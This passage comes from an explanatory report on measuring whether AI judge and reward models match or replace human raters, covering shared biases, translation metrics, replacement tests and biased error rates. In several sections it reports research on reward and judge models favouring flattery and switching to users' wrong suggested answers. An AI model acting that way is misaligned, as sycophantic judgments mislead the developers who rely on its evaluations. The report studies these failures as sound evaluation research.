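| Agreement with the majority of a very large panel | 90% | 100% | 80% |

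The majority-view model is less accurate than the average rater, yet the rule certifies it as superhuman because its 100% agreement with the panel's label exceeds the bound of 92%. The perfect judge fails the test and agrees with individual raters less often than they agree with each other. The same happens with a panel of only three raters. The majority-view model matches that panel's label 95.1% of the time, which passes even the looser bound of 94.5%, while the perfect judge matches it 83.7% of the time. Testing more questions pushes the confidence score for the false certification toward 1.

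The first assumption holds in this example. A rater is right 82% of the time overall and 90% of the time when another rater is right. The second assumption fails completely, because the model repeats the large panel's mistake every time. With e = 20%, r = 0 and s = 1, the formula gives the model's true accuracy, 100% − 20% = 80%.

Xu and colleagues call the second assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. But a model trained on human labels may not satisfy it, because it can learn what causes the panel's mistakes and repeat them more often than chance. The researchers also defend the first assumption partly by noting that raters may share a background that affects their decisions. If the model learns from people with that same background, this is a reason to doubt the second assumption. The colour and shape tests couldn't reveal this problem because those models learned from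 generated images and had no human mistakes to copy.

A fairly small number of mistakes shared by SemBERT and the human labels would undo the SNLI result. SemBERT scores four percentage points above the tighter upper bound on the raters' accuracy. If the combined human label were wrong on 8% of items, and SemBERT repeated the mistake on three quarters of those items and was right on the rest, its true accuracy would be 91.9% − 0.08 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 87.9%. That equals the upper bound, so the labels would no longer prove that SemBERT is better than the raters. It might still be better, because the raters' real accuracy could be lower than the bound.

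Resnick and colleagues give a simpler example of how classifiers with the same agreement can differ in accuracy. If human labels are right on 90% of items, a perfect classifier agrees with them 90% of the time. A second classifier that repeats all of the human mistakes and makes different mistakes on another 10% of items also agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but it is right on only 80% of items. Any accuracy between 80% and 100% is compatible with 90% agreement, even though we know exactly how accurate the human labels are. To narrow the range, researchers have to know or assume how the classifier's mistakes relate to the human ones.

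The most direct solution, which Xu and colleagues recommend, is to obtain correct answers for some items. An expert who checks only the items on which the model and the panel disagree will find mistakes, since at least one of them must be wrong on each, but will miss every mistake they share. In the example with the very large panel, the majority-view model and the panel never disagree, so the expert would have nothing to check. If the expert instead checked 100 randomly chosen questions, about 20 would turn out to have the wrong label. The researchers could also score the model and individual raters directly on those questions, although a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

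Extra opinions don't solve the problem if they come from people or models with the same bias. Suppose 80% of a dataset's labels are right, and checkers approve every correct label and 60% of the wrong ones. One approval raises the probability that a label is right from 80% to 87%. Ten approvals raise it to 99.8% if the checkers' mistakes are independent, but it stays at 87% if they all approve the same wrong labels.

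Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this result. A system that treats every approval as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when the checkers share a persistent bias. Their own system tracks both whether a repeatedly approved label is correct and whether a shared bias supports it. It can then request a fresh label or a final ruling instead of another check. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the expected loss from errors and checking costs by 4.65% on average, compared with a system that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain is small, and a fresh label helps only if the bias affects it differently.

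### Biases that raters and models share

Training can lead a model to share raters' mistakes even when the training process works correctly. On the 20% of questions in the example where most people choose wrongly, the best prediction of their choice is the wrong answer, so a well-trained reward model becomes something like the majority-view model. Random slips mostly cancel out over many examples, but a mistake that most raters make is part of the pattern the model learns. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly concludes that judge models fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably inherit the raters' biases.

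Whether a bias raises a model's agreement with human raters depends on how many raters share it. Suppose 60% of raters choose the wrong one of two answers because it is longer. A model that always prefers the longer answer will agree with a randomly chosen rater on that item 60% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree only 40% of the time. If only 30% of raters choose the longer answer, the model will agree with them less often than the perfect judge would. A model can therefore exaggerate a human bias and still gain agreement, as long as most raters show that bias on the items being judged.

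In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such biases in both human and model choices. They sampled 2,500 examples used to train reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On pairs that differed in structure, reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and conflicted with the human majority only about 15% of the time, so the majority must usually have preferred the structured version too.

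A preference for lists is a mistake when raters are supposed to judge accuracy and the tidier answer is wrong, as in the rice example. Otherwise it may be reasonable, since lists can be easier to read.

Other features gave different results. Across all five features in the study, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For vague answers and unnecessary jargon, reward models conflicted with people more than half the time. General-purpose language models used as judges chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. Comparing these models with people would expose much of the problem, because most people don't share the preference for flattery.

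A judge may share the direction of a human bias, such as a preference for longer answers, without making exactly the same mistakes. In AlpacaEval, a rule that always picks the longer answer came close to matching an individual rater. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length affects human choices, and that training a model on human feedback can greatly amplify a slight preference for longer answers. It also cites studies in which judge models' preference for length differed from people's.

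The evidence on whether people prefer answers that agree with the user is mixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why a politically balanced dataset wouldn't remove this bias. If raters favour left-wing answers for left-wing users and right-wing answers for right-wing users, a reward model can learn to favour agreement even if the data support both sides equally. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people showed no clear preference for flattering answers. This result may be compatible with Sharma's, because the rewritten answers in the experiment added open praise, which readers can notice and dislike more easily than quiet agreement.

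Questions with an answer key show that reward models' tendency to agree with users can cause errors. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model would otherwise get right. Five reward models switched to the user's answer in 22% to 55% of these cases on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and in up to 87% on a set of maths problems. To find out how many of these errors people share, researchers would need to give people the same questions and see whether they switch on the same ones.

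Instructions may not be enough to prevent such errors. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers, guided by a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Developers could see and change that weight because this reward model scores answers on a list of named features. The same tendency would be harder to find in an ordinary reward model.

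Judge models also share mistakes with each other that people don't make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers without an explanation. On all seven datasets with ordered ratings, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On ratings of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. When Jev was confident but contradicted the human label, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

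Errors that models share only with each other lower their agreement with people, so they make a false claim of human-level judgment less likely. They also make a panel of judge models a poor substitute for correct answers. But Rao and Callison-Burch count any departure from the human label as an error, and point out that noisy labels or a common difference in strictness could produce the same pattern of shared errors. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

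In one of their datasets, a rule also beat human raters without reading the answers. The dataset contains answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by Reddit users and some by ChatGPT. A rule based only on who had written each answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time, while individual raters matched the average of the other raters 55.4% of the time. The two figures are measured against slightly different targets, but the gap is large. None of the judge models was significantly more accurate than the rule, so their high agreement with people on this dataset is no evidence that they assessed the answers well.

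Researchers sometimes try to make a model judge agree more with people by correcting systematic differences between their judgments. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that such differences can come from bias in the model, from bias in the people, or from neither. Correcting them makes sense if the goal is to predict what people will say. If the goal is accuracy, a correction can replace the model's right answers with the raters' mistakes, which raises its agreement with people but makes it less accurate.

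### Automatic scoring of translations

Machine translation is a good test of these ideas because researchers have compared automatic scores with human ratings of translations for decades. An automatic metric scores each translation, much as a reward model scores a chatbot's answer. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranks human raters alongside the metrics by how well they agree with a human standard.

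The researchers used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, covering four translation directions, such as English to German. For each test set, they used one set of human ratings as the standard. These ratings came from experienced annotators using a method called MQM, in which they marked every error in a translation and classified its type and severity. The researchers treated other sets of human ratings as competitors. Some also used MQM, while others used quicker methods, such as a single score from 0 to 100. No rater contributed to both the standard and a competing set, since that would have inflated human agreement.

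The first of two measures tests whether an evaluator ranks whole translation systems in the same order as the standard, with similar statistical confidence. The second tests whether it ranks different translations of the same passage in the same order, including ties. This table gives the best human and the best metric on each measure:

| Test set | Ranking systems: human | Ranking systems: metric | Ranking single translations: human | Ranking single translations: metric |
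|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | 96.5% | 86.8% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Chinese–English 2020 | 92.1% | 72.6% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| English–German 2022 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| English–Chinese 2022 | 87.2% | 87.7% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| English–German 2023 | 93.5% | 94.5% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 95.5% | 93.2% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 80.1% | 86.1% | 63.8% | 69.2% |

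People were clearly ahead in 2020, but on the later test sets the best metrics were usually level with them or ahead. The comparison in the table favours the metrics somewhat, because it uses the best of more than twenty metrics but the best of only one to six human sets. However, when Proietti and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance, metrics still often ranked level with or above human evaluators. The result held when they used other human ratings as the standard.

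The researchers still think it is premature to claim that metrics have reached human level. One reason is that the measure for single translations may favour metrics, which produce finely graded numbers, while people give whole scores and so produce many ties. When the researchers made the quicker ratings the standard for English–Spanish, the careful MQM annotators scored only 34.6% on single translations, while BLEU, an old metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, scored 49.4%. It is hard to believe that BLEU judges translations better than professionals who mark every error, so the format of the scores probably explains much of this difference.

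Poor human ratings could also make the metrics look better. In the 2023 English–German test set, most human evaluators fell into the same statistical group as BLEU when ranking systems. Unclear guidelines or less able raters may be responsible. That test set also had only 145 passages that every human evaluator had rated, which makes the estimates unreliable.

The translations may also have been too easy to judge. One metric in the English–Spanish comparison scores only fluency, so it can't detect when a fluent translation changes the meaning of the original. It statistically tied with the human evaluator at ranking systems (78.5% against 80.1%) and scored higher at ranking single translations (66.4% against 63.8%). Proietti and colleagues suggest that the translations may have differed mainly in minor aspects of fluency. If so, the test set couldn't show whether a metric can detect errors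 in meaning.

In the reversed English–Spanish comparison, the two sets of human ratings matched each other at 80.1% on ranking systems. The metric COMET-22 matched one set at 82.4% and the other at 86.9%, so it was closer to both human sets than they were to each other. We would expect this result from a metric that judges more accurately than either group of raters, but also from one that has learned the tastes and mistakes both groups share. The second explanation is harder to rule out because the fluency metric matched the two sets at 78.5% and 79.1%, almost as well as they matched each other.

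When metrics were far behind people, a higher score was good evidence of improvement. Now that some metrics rank above human evaluators, a higher score may mean that a new metric judges better, or only that it follows one rating method or one group of raters more closely. Proietti and colleagues cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers optimised it to match the raters.

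They suggest harder test sets, texts unlike the metrics' training data, better human ratings, several ratings per translation and more passages. More passages would reduce chance variation, and more ratings would reduce the effect of random slips, but neither would remove a preference that most raters share. Harder material is more promising, particularly if researchers know in advance what is wrong with it. Earlier studies found that metrics can miss errors such as the wrong number, gender or sense of a word. If researchers take an accurate translation and change "two tablets a day" to "ten tablets a day", they know which version is better without asking raters, and can test both people and metrics on the pair.

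## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

Developers with items to label often only need to know whether they can use a judge model instead of hiring another rater, which is a narrower question than whether the model is more accurate than people. A replacement test gives a yes-or-no answer by checking whether the model's labels match the human labels about as well as another person's would.

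Testing whether a model judges "about as well" as a person requires a margin for how much the two may differ. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference, and a small study may fail to find one simply because it is small. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the model is worse than a person by at least the margin, and the model passes only if the data contradict this. An equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction, so a model fails if the data don't rule out that it is better than a person by more than the margin.

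In the first *EUDAIMONIA* check, the 95% interval for the judge's agreement ran from 9 percentage points below the human rate to 4.5 points above it. The judge would pass both kinds of test with a margin of 10 points but fail both with a margin of 5, because the data are compatible with a shortfall of 9. Failing would mean that 90 items are too few to rule out a shortfall of more than 5 points, not that the judge is worse than a rater.

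### Holding out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a non-inferiority test for judge models. They recommend at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. The test has four steps:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, score this rater's label and the model's label by how well they match the remaining raters' labels. For categories, the score is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label.
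2. Calculate ρᶠ, the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the held-out rater, and ρʰ, the share on which the rater scores at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is the margin. If the result is statistically significant, the model "wins" against this rater.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. The share it wins against is its winning rate.

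For example, suppose three raters and a model compare 100 pairs of answers, and one rater is held out. The model and the held-out rater make the same choice on 72 pairs. On another 8, they make different choices, but the other two raters also disagree with each other. These 80 pairs are ties. On the remaining 20, the other two raters both agree with the held-out rater 11 times and with the model 9 times. Ties count toward both scores, so ρᶠ is 80 + 9 = 89% for the model and ρʰ is 80 + 11 = 91% for the held-out rater.

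With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.04, which is not significant after correcting for three tests. With a margin of 0.15, it is about 0.002, so the model wins even though the rater matched the others slightly more often than the model did. A win therefore means the model is probably not worse than the rater by more than the margin.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 when they are experts. They reason that experts are expensive and hard to find, so a model that replaces one saves more.

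The judge that provably does best on this test always gives the majority label when the ratings are categories, and the average when they are numerical scores. It does at least as well as every held-out rater on every item. A judge that gives the correct answer when most raters are wrong does worse.

### Replacing one label in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each rater to be identifiable across many items, preferably at least 30. Large projects often have hundreds of people label a few items each, and some published datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet the requirements of existing replacement tests. Their own test requires only that each item have at least three labels.

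The AltRA-Test draws three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set, Rₕ. It then replaces one randomly chosen label per item with the model's label and calculates alpha again, Rₘ. A computer repeats this hundreds of times, each time with a new random sample of the items and of their labels. This technique, called a bootstrap, shows how much the result depends on chance. The model passes if at least 95% of the repetitions satisfy

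Rₘ − Rₕ + 0.1 × (1 − Rₕ) > 0

The last term is the margin, which is 10% of the disagreement among people. If people have an alpha of 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04, so the panels that include the model need an alpha above 0.56. The margin shrinks in proportion for panels larger than three, because a single replaced label affects a smaller share of the pairs.

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the model with each rater separately, so even a very good or very bad rater counts only once. The AltRA-Test compares the model with a typical label from the pool, which gives someone who labelled thousands of items much more influence than someone who labelled ten.

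### How much worse a passing model can be

A margin of 0.1 means something different in each test. With three raters and yes-or-no labels, the gap between ρʰ and ρᶠ in the Alternative Annotator Test is exactly the gap between two agreement rates. A margin of 0.2 therefore lets the model agree with the other raters up to 20 percentage points less often than the held-out rater does. If raters are right with probability p, the model is right with probability q and all mistakes are independent, that gap equals (p − q)(2p − 1). With enough items, the model passes if

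q > p − ε / (2p − 1)

In the AltRA-Test, replacing one of three human labels with the model's changes two of the three pairs of labels. If the model uses each label as often as people do, the panel's alpha changes by two thirds of the difference between the model's alpha with people and people's alpha with each other. A 10% increase in the panel's disagreement therefore allows the model to disagree with people 15% more than they disagree with each other.

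This table shows the lowest accuracy with which a model could pass each test, given unlimited items, independent mistakes and two equally common labels:

| Accuracy of each rater | Alternative Annotator Test, margin 0.1 | Alternative Annotator Test, margin 0.2 | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 73% | 93% |
| 90% | 78% | 65% | 87% |
| 80% | 63% | 47% | 72% |

With a margin of 0.2, even a judge that tosses a coin could pass against raters who are right 80% of the time. Calderon and colleagues intend that margin only for reliable experts and recommend smaller ones when raters agree less, so their advice on choosing the margin is essential to the test. In practice, a model tested on 50 or 100 items needs to do better than the table suggests, because it also has to overcome sampling error.

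The choice of margin largely decided the results in their own experiments. When they varied it for four models, none passed with a margin below 0.05, except on one dataset, and nearly all passed with a margin above 0.3. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results could therefore get almost any verdict they want.

The AltRA-Test has a stricter margin in the table, but it becomes more lenient as people agree less. A random judge has an alpha of about 0 with people, so by the calculation above it could pass with enough items whenever human alpha (people's alpha with each other) is below 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when human alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

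They also simulated models with different levels of accuracy and compared the verdicts with the known answers. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the raters passed, as did about 1% of those that were less accurate. The highest false-pass rate was 8%, for a model only slightly less accurate than the raters. These figures suggest that the test rarely passes models that are clearly worse than people, but its margin allows some slightly worse models to pass.

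### Which judges pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Their published winning rates show that 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset passed when the prompt contained no examples. All six models passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews. No model passed on ratings of summaries without examples, but two did when the researchers added four examples to the prompt.

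No model passed on the MT-Bench comparisons, where Zheng and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4 matches human preferences as well as people match each other's. The newer GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out expert on 77% of pairs, but with no examples in the prompt it didn't win against any of the three experts, even with a margin of 0.2. This doesn't refute the earlier conclusion, because each expert had labelled only about 82 of the pairs in this test. Most pairs also had just two human labels, so a held-out expert's label could usually be compared with only one other person's.

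Results also varied within a task, and a single verdict for the whole task would hide that variation. For photographs of skin lesions, every model passed the test on features related to colour, such as a bluish glow, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

A poor judge can pass the test when labels are lopsided. In the summary data, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. A judge that gave every summary the top score would pass, because it would tie with the held-out expert on at least 89% of items. Mistral-v3 passed on consistency in a similar way, by giving high scores about as often as the experts did, even though its scores over the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with the human ratings. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels when labels are this uneven. The AltRA-Test is less vulnerable because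 alpha corrects for chance. In simulations, a judge that always gave the most common label passed only when human agreement was near zero, and even then in at most 32% of runs.

In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, a judge model won against all three experts on 50 answers. Winning is hard with so few answers. If a judge and an expert tied on 60% of them, for instance, a margin of 0.2 would let the judge win only if the expert led by at most about two percentage points. But the experts' weighted kappa with each other was 0.49, so they often gave the same answer different grades. The result supports using the judge in place of one more expert of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that the grades are right.

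Omar and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, using 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. That rose to 95 when each judge used whichever prompt worked best for it. The second figure is probably too high, because each judge had several chances to pass on the same items.

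Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on the restaurant ratings, and none passed on judging how lonely the writer of a text was. The human raters had an alpha of 0.90 on the loneliness task, and replacing one label with the best model's reduced it to 0.61. People comparing synthetic voices had an alpha of 0.01, so a judge that passes on that task has matched raters who hardly agree more than chance would predict.

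In 49 of the 71 passing combinations, replacing a human label with the model's label raised agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model is a better choice than another rater from the same pool. This is true if the goal is agreement with the pool, but a model that repeats a common human mistake also raises agreement.

In one of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, people had sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The correct categories were already known, so the statistical test's results could be checked against them. The average rater was right on 94% of the 300 images used. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least that accurate, and 8 of those passed the statistical test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

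This is good evidence that the test can pick out accurate judges, but the task suits the test unusually well. Raters are nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cat, so agreeing with them is almost the same as being right. Raters may share more mistakes when they compare chatbot answers. The 45 combinations include the same models with different prompts, so they are not 45 independent confirmations.

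### Judges that agree with people too well

A non-inferiority test has no upper limit, so a model can pass by agreeing with people more often than they agree with each other. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) put such models in a separate category in *Judge's Verdict*. They asked 54 models to score 1,994 answers by comparing each with a reference answer. Three experts scored the same answers as wrong, partly right or right.

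The researchers first removed models whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the experts' average, which left 36. Correlation can't detect a judge that is consistently too harsh, so they then calculated each model's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the kappas between the experts:

z = (model's average kappa − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

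A model is called human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and super-consistent if z is above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

The standard deviation in this score measures how much the pairs of experts differ, not how much chance affects the result, so the score isn't the result of a significance test, though it looks like one. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. If the three kappas are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.81, a model counts as human-like with a kappa between about 0.76 and 0.80. If they are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.86, the range is about 0.71 to 0.85. A single unusual expert can therefore make it much easier for a model to count as human-like, and adding more items doesn't fix this.

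The boundary between the categories is also arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.5 instead of 1 would give 12 human-like and 6 super-consistent models, while 1.5 would give 29 human-like models and no super-consistent ones. The highest kappa for a model was 0.813, only slightly above the average of 0.801 that Han and colleagues give for agreement between experts. The z-scores seem to be based on a lower average, since a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of almost exactly 0.

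"Super-consistent" is a confusing name because the score measures how well a model agrees with the experts, not whether it gives the same rating twice. Han and colleagues say that such a model may be more reliable than a person or may oversimplify complex judgments. Their data aren't enough to tell which. Greater reliability is more plausible here than in a comparison of writing styles, because the judges and experts had a reference answer to check against.

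When researchers want to study how people differ, a judge that raises agreement is a problem even if it is reliable. Suppose opinion splits 60–40 on every pair of answers. Adding a model that always picks the more popular answer to a panel of two people raises average agreement between panel members from 52% to about 57%. The panel looks more reliable, but it underrepresents the 40% who prefer the other answer.

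Omar and colleagues therefore offer an equivalence version of their test, in which the model's label can't lower or raise the panel's agreement by more than the margin. The model in this example could then fail for being too consistent. A model that makes fewer mistakes than people could also fail, because its labels vary less than theirs. In simulations, the equivalence version reduced the share of more accurate models that passed from 98% to 3%. An equivalence test should fail such models, since a much more accurate rater doesn't resemble the people it would replace.

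Equivalence is also harder to show. With a slightly wider margin of 12.5% of human disagreement, simulated models that were exactly as accurate as the raters passed 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. Failing the test in a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that the model differs from people.

A model can agree with raters as well as they agree with each other and still not represent all of them. In another simulation, raters belonged to two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group often passed the test, sometimes even when it was less careful than the raters. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it was more careful than the raters.

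If researchers know which group each rater belongs to, they can run the test separately for each group. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, a set of conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers drew labels from all the raters. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one also failed in two other groups.

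The researchers conclude that the test exposed a misalignment with Latinx raters, but the evidence is weak. The models failed narrowly, and running 13 tests makes a chance failure more likely. Latinx raters also had the highest agreement of any group, with an alpha of 0.25, so the margin was smallest for them and the human standard was highest. In 8 of the 13 groups, alpha was below the researchers' recommended minimum of 0.2, so a pass in those groups is also hard to interpret.

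### How many people a model can stand in for

Resnick and colleagues developed rater equivalence, a measure that gives a number rather than a yes-or-no answer. Researchers choose one rater at random as the reference and score the model by how well it predicts that rater's labels. They score panels of one, two, three or more other raters the same way, combining each panel's labels by majority vote or another rule. A power curve plots the panels' scores against their size. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

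Suppose again that every rater is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and that all mistakes are independent. With majority votes, the power curve is:

| Panel size | Agreement with the reference rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |
| 7 | 78.0% |
| 11 | 79.3% |
| Very large | 80.0% |

A judge model that is right 90% of the time agrees with the reference rater 74% of the time, which is equivalent to a panel of slightly more than three raters. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees 77% of the time, equivalent to a panel of between five and six. These equivalents are more useful to a developer than a passing test result, because the developer can use them to estimate how many human labels per item the model could replace. The model and the panels are compared with the same reference rater, so noise in that rater's labels doesn't favour either side.

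Estimates of rater equivalence become unreliable for good models because the curve of agreement against panel size flattens. Panels of 7 and 11 differ by only 1.3 percentage points, about the standard error of an agreement rate measured on 1,000 items. The same model could easily seem equivalent to seven raters in one sample and eleven in the next. Researchers who report rater equivalence should therefore give an interval with the estimate.

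On questions of taste, a model may not have a rater equivalence. When opinion splits 60–40 on every pair, a model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with the reference rater 60% of the time. A panel of three agrees 53% of the time, a panel of five 54%, and no finite panel reaches 60%.

Like the other measures, rater equivalence depends on the raters. A model worth five inexperienced crowd workers may be worth less than one specialist.

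### What a pass leaves open

The four procedures compare models with people in different ways:

| Procedure | What it measures | Human standard | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | Whether the model matches the other raters nearly as well as a held-out rater does | Each rater separately | How much worse the model is within the margin, and how good the raters are |
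| AltRA-Test | Whether a panel agrees nearly as well after the model replaces one label | A typical label from the pool | Whether the model represents smaller groups |
| Z-score used by Han and colleagues | Where the model's kappa falls relative to the kappas between experts | Three pairs of experts | How much chance affected the result, and why a model agrees more than people do |
| Rater equivalence | How large a panel predicts another rater as well as the model does | Panels of different sizes | Whether the panel's answers are right |

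All four tests rely on human labels, so none can detect a mistake that the model and most of the raters share. Omar and colleagues call this a limit of every such test. They simulated shared bias by giving each item one wrong label that accounted for half of all mistakes, and only 2% of the less accurate models passed. However, even their least accurate raters chose the right label more often than that wrong label. The simulation therefore leaves out the more worrying items, on which most people choose the wrong answer.

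Replacement tests also measure the effect of replacing one rater, while developers often want to replace them all. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority label is right on 89.6% of items. If a model that is right 72% of the time replaces one of them, the majority is still right on 87% of items, because the two remaining people can outvote the model. If the developer then uses only the model, accuracy falls to 72%. Even a model as accurate as one rater would lower accuracy from the original 89.6% to 80%. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers can confidently rely on a model's labels once it passes the test, but this is safe only if one rater's labels would have been good enough.

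The best defence of these tests is that replacing a rater is a decision about cost and requires no claim about truth. A company that would have accepted another crowd worker's labels without checking them has little reason to demand more from a model. A cheaper but less accurate judge may even lead to better decisions. Suppose a new chatbot gives the better answer in 55% of comparisons. A thousand labels from people who are right 90% of the time would put its win rate at about 54%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Ten thousand labels from a model that is right 80% of the time would put it at about 53%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The model's less accurate labels would together provide stronger evidence that the new chatbot is better, as long as the model's mistakes don't favour either chatbot.

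This defence works for the company with the crowd workers, but it is weaker when mistakes have serious consequences. The usual margins for the Alternative Annotator Test are widest for experts because experts cost the most. But developers often hire experts because a wrong label could do serious harm, for example when doctors examine skin lesions. Calderon and colleagues say that the consequences of mistakes can be a reason to choose a different margin. To choose one on that basis, a developer has to know how many more mistakes the model would make and how serious they would be, and agreement with raters doesn't measure either.

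Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the Alternative Annotator Test for cases where correct answers are available. It scores the model and each person against those answers instead of against the other raters, with a margin of zero, so a win means that the model was significantly more accurate than that person. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model scores above the human average of 60, but its winning rate is at most one third because two of the three people did better.

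## Why two judges with the same agreement can differ in quality

An agreement rate reflects how many mistakes a judge makes, but not which system they help or which items they occur on. Ten thousand labels from a cheap judge model can be better evidence than a thousand labels from people, though only if the model's mistakes don't favour either of the systems it compares.

### Random and one-directional errors

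Suppose chatbot X really gives the better answer to 60% of questions and chatbot Y to the other 40%. Two judge models each identify the better answer 80% of the time. The first judge's mistakes are random, so it picks X on 80% of the questions that X should win and on 20% of those that Y should win:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

The second judge's mistakes all favour Y, perhaps because Y writes longer answers. It gives Y the 40% of questions that Y should win and another 20% that X should win, which leaves X with a win rate of 40%. A developer will therefore choose the worse chatbot if they rely on this judge instead of the first.

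In general, let w be X's true win rate, a the share of all items on which the judge wrongly picks Y, and b the share on which it wrongly picks X. Then

accuracy = 1 − (a + b)

measured win rate = w − a + b

A judge's accuracy depends on how many mistakes it makes in total, but the win rate it reports also depends on how many more of them favour one side than the other. Random mistakes lower X's win rate from 10 points above 50% to 6 points above, and a developer can compensate by using about 2.8 times as many questions. More questions don't help with the second judge. With 1,000 questions, the 40% win rate it gives X is more than six standard errors below 50%, so a larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong winner. In a closer contest, less bias is enough to reverse the result. If X's true win rate is 52%, a judge that is right 97% of the time will still name the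 wrong winner if all its mistakes favour Y.

Agreement with people doesn't separate the two judges either. If raters are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the judges', both judges agree with a rater on 68% of questions, exactly as often as two raters agree with each other. Comparing win rates is a better check, and it needs no extra labels. The raters' choices give X a win rate of 56%, so the second judge's 40% would look too low. This check fails only if the raters favour Y too.

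With an answer key, researchers can count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, compares a GPT-5 judge with exact matching on 70,431 model answers to questions with whole-number solutions. The two methods agree on 99.31% of the answers. The judge accepted 351 that exact matching rejected, and rejected 132 that exact matching accepted. Such an uneven split is unlikely to be chance, so the judge is probably slightly lenient, although *KCSAT-ML* concludes that it has no systematic tendency in either direction. The difference raises scores by only about 0.3 percentage points, which matters only when two models are nearly tied.

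The mix of right and wrong answers also affects how much a judge's one-directional errors distort its results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses VerifyBench, a set of reasoning questions where judges decide whether an answer is right. In the easier part, exactly half the answers are right, so the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects right ones add up to 2 × (1 − accuracy). For a judge with 90% accuracy, the sum is 20%. One such judge might accept 20% of wrong answers and reject no right ones, while another does the reverse. In the harder part, only 29% of answers are right. With the same error rates, the first judge would mark 43% of answers as right and the second 23%.

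### Errors on one kind of item

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested over 100 reward models and judge models in six areas. In most of them, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Two of the models have the same average:

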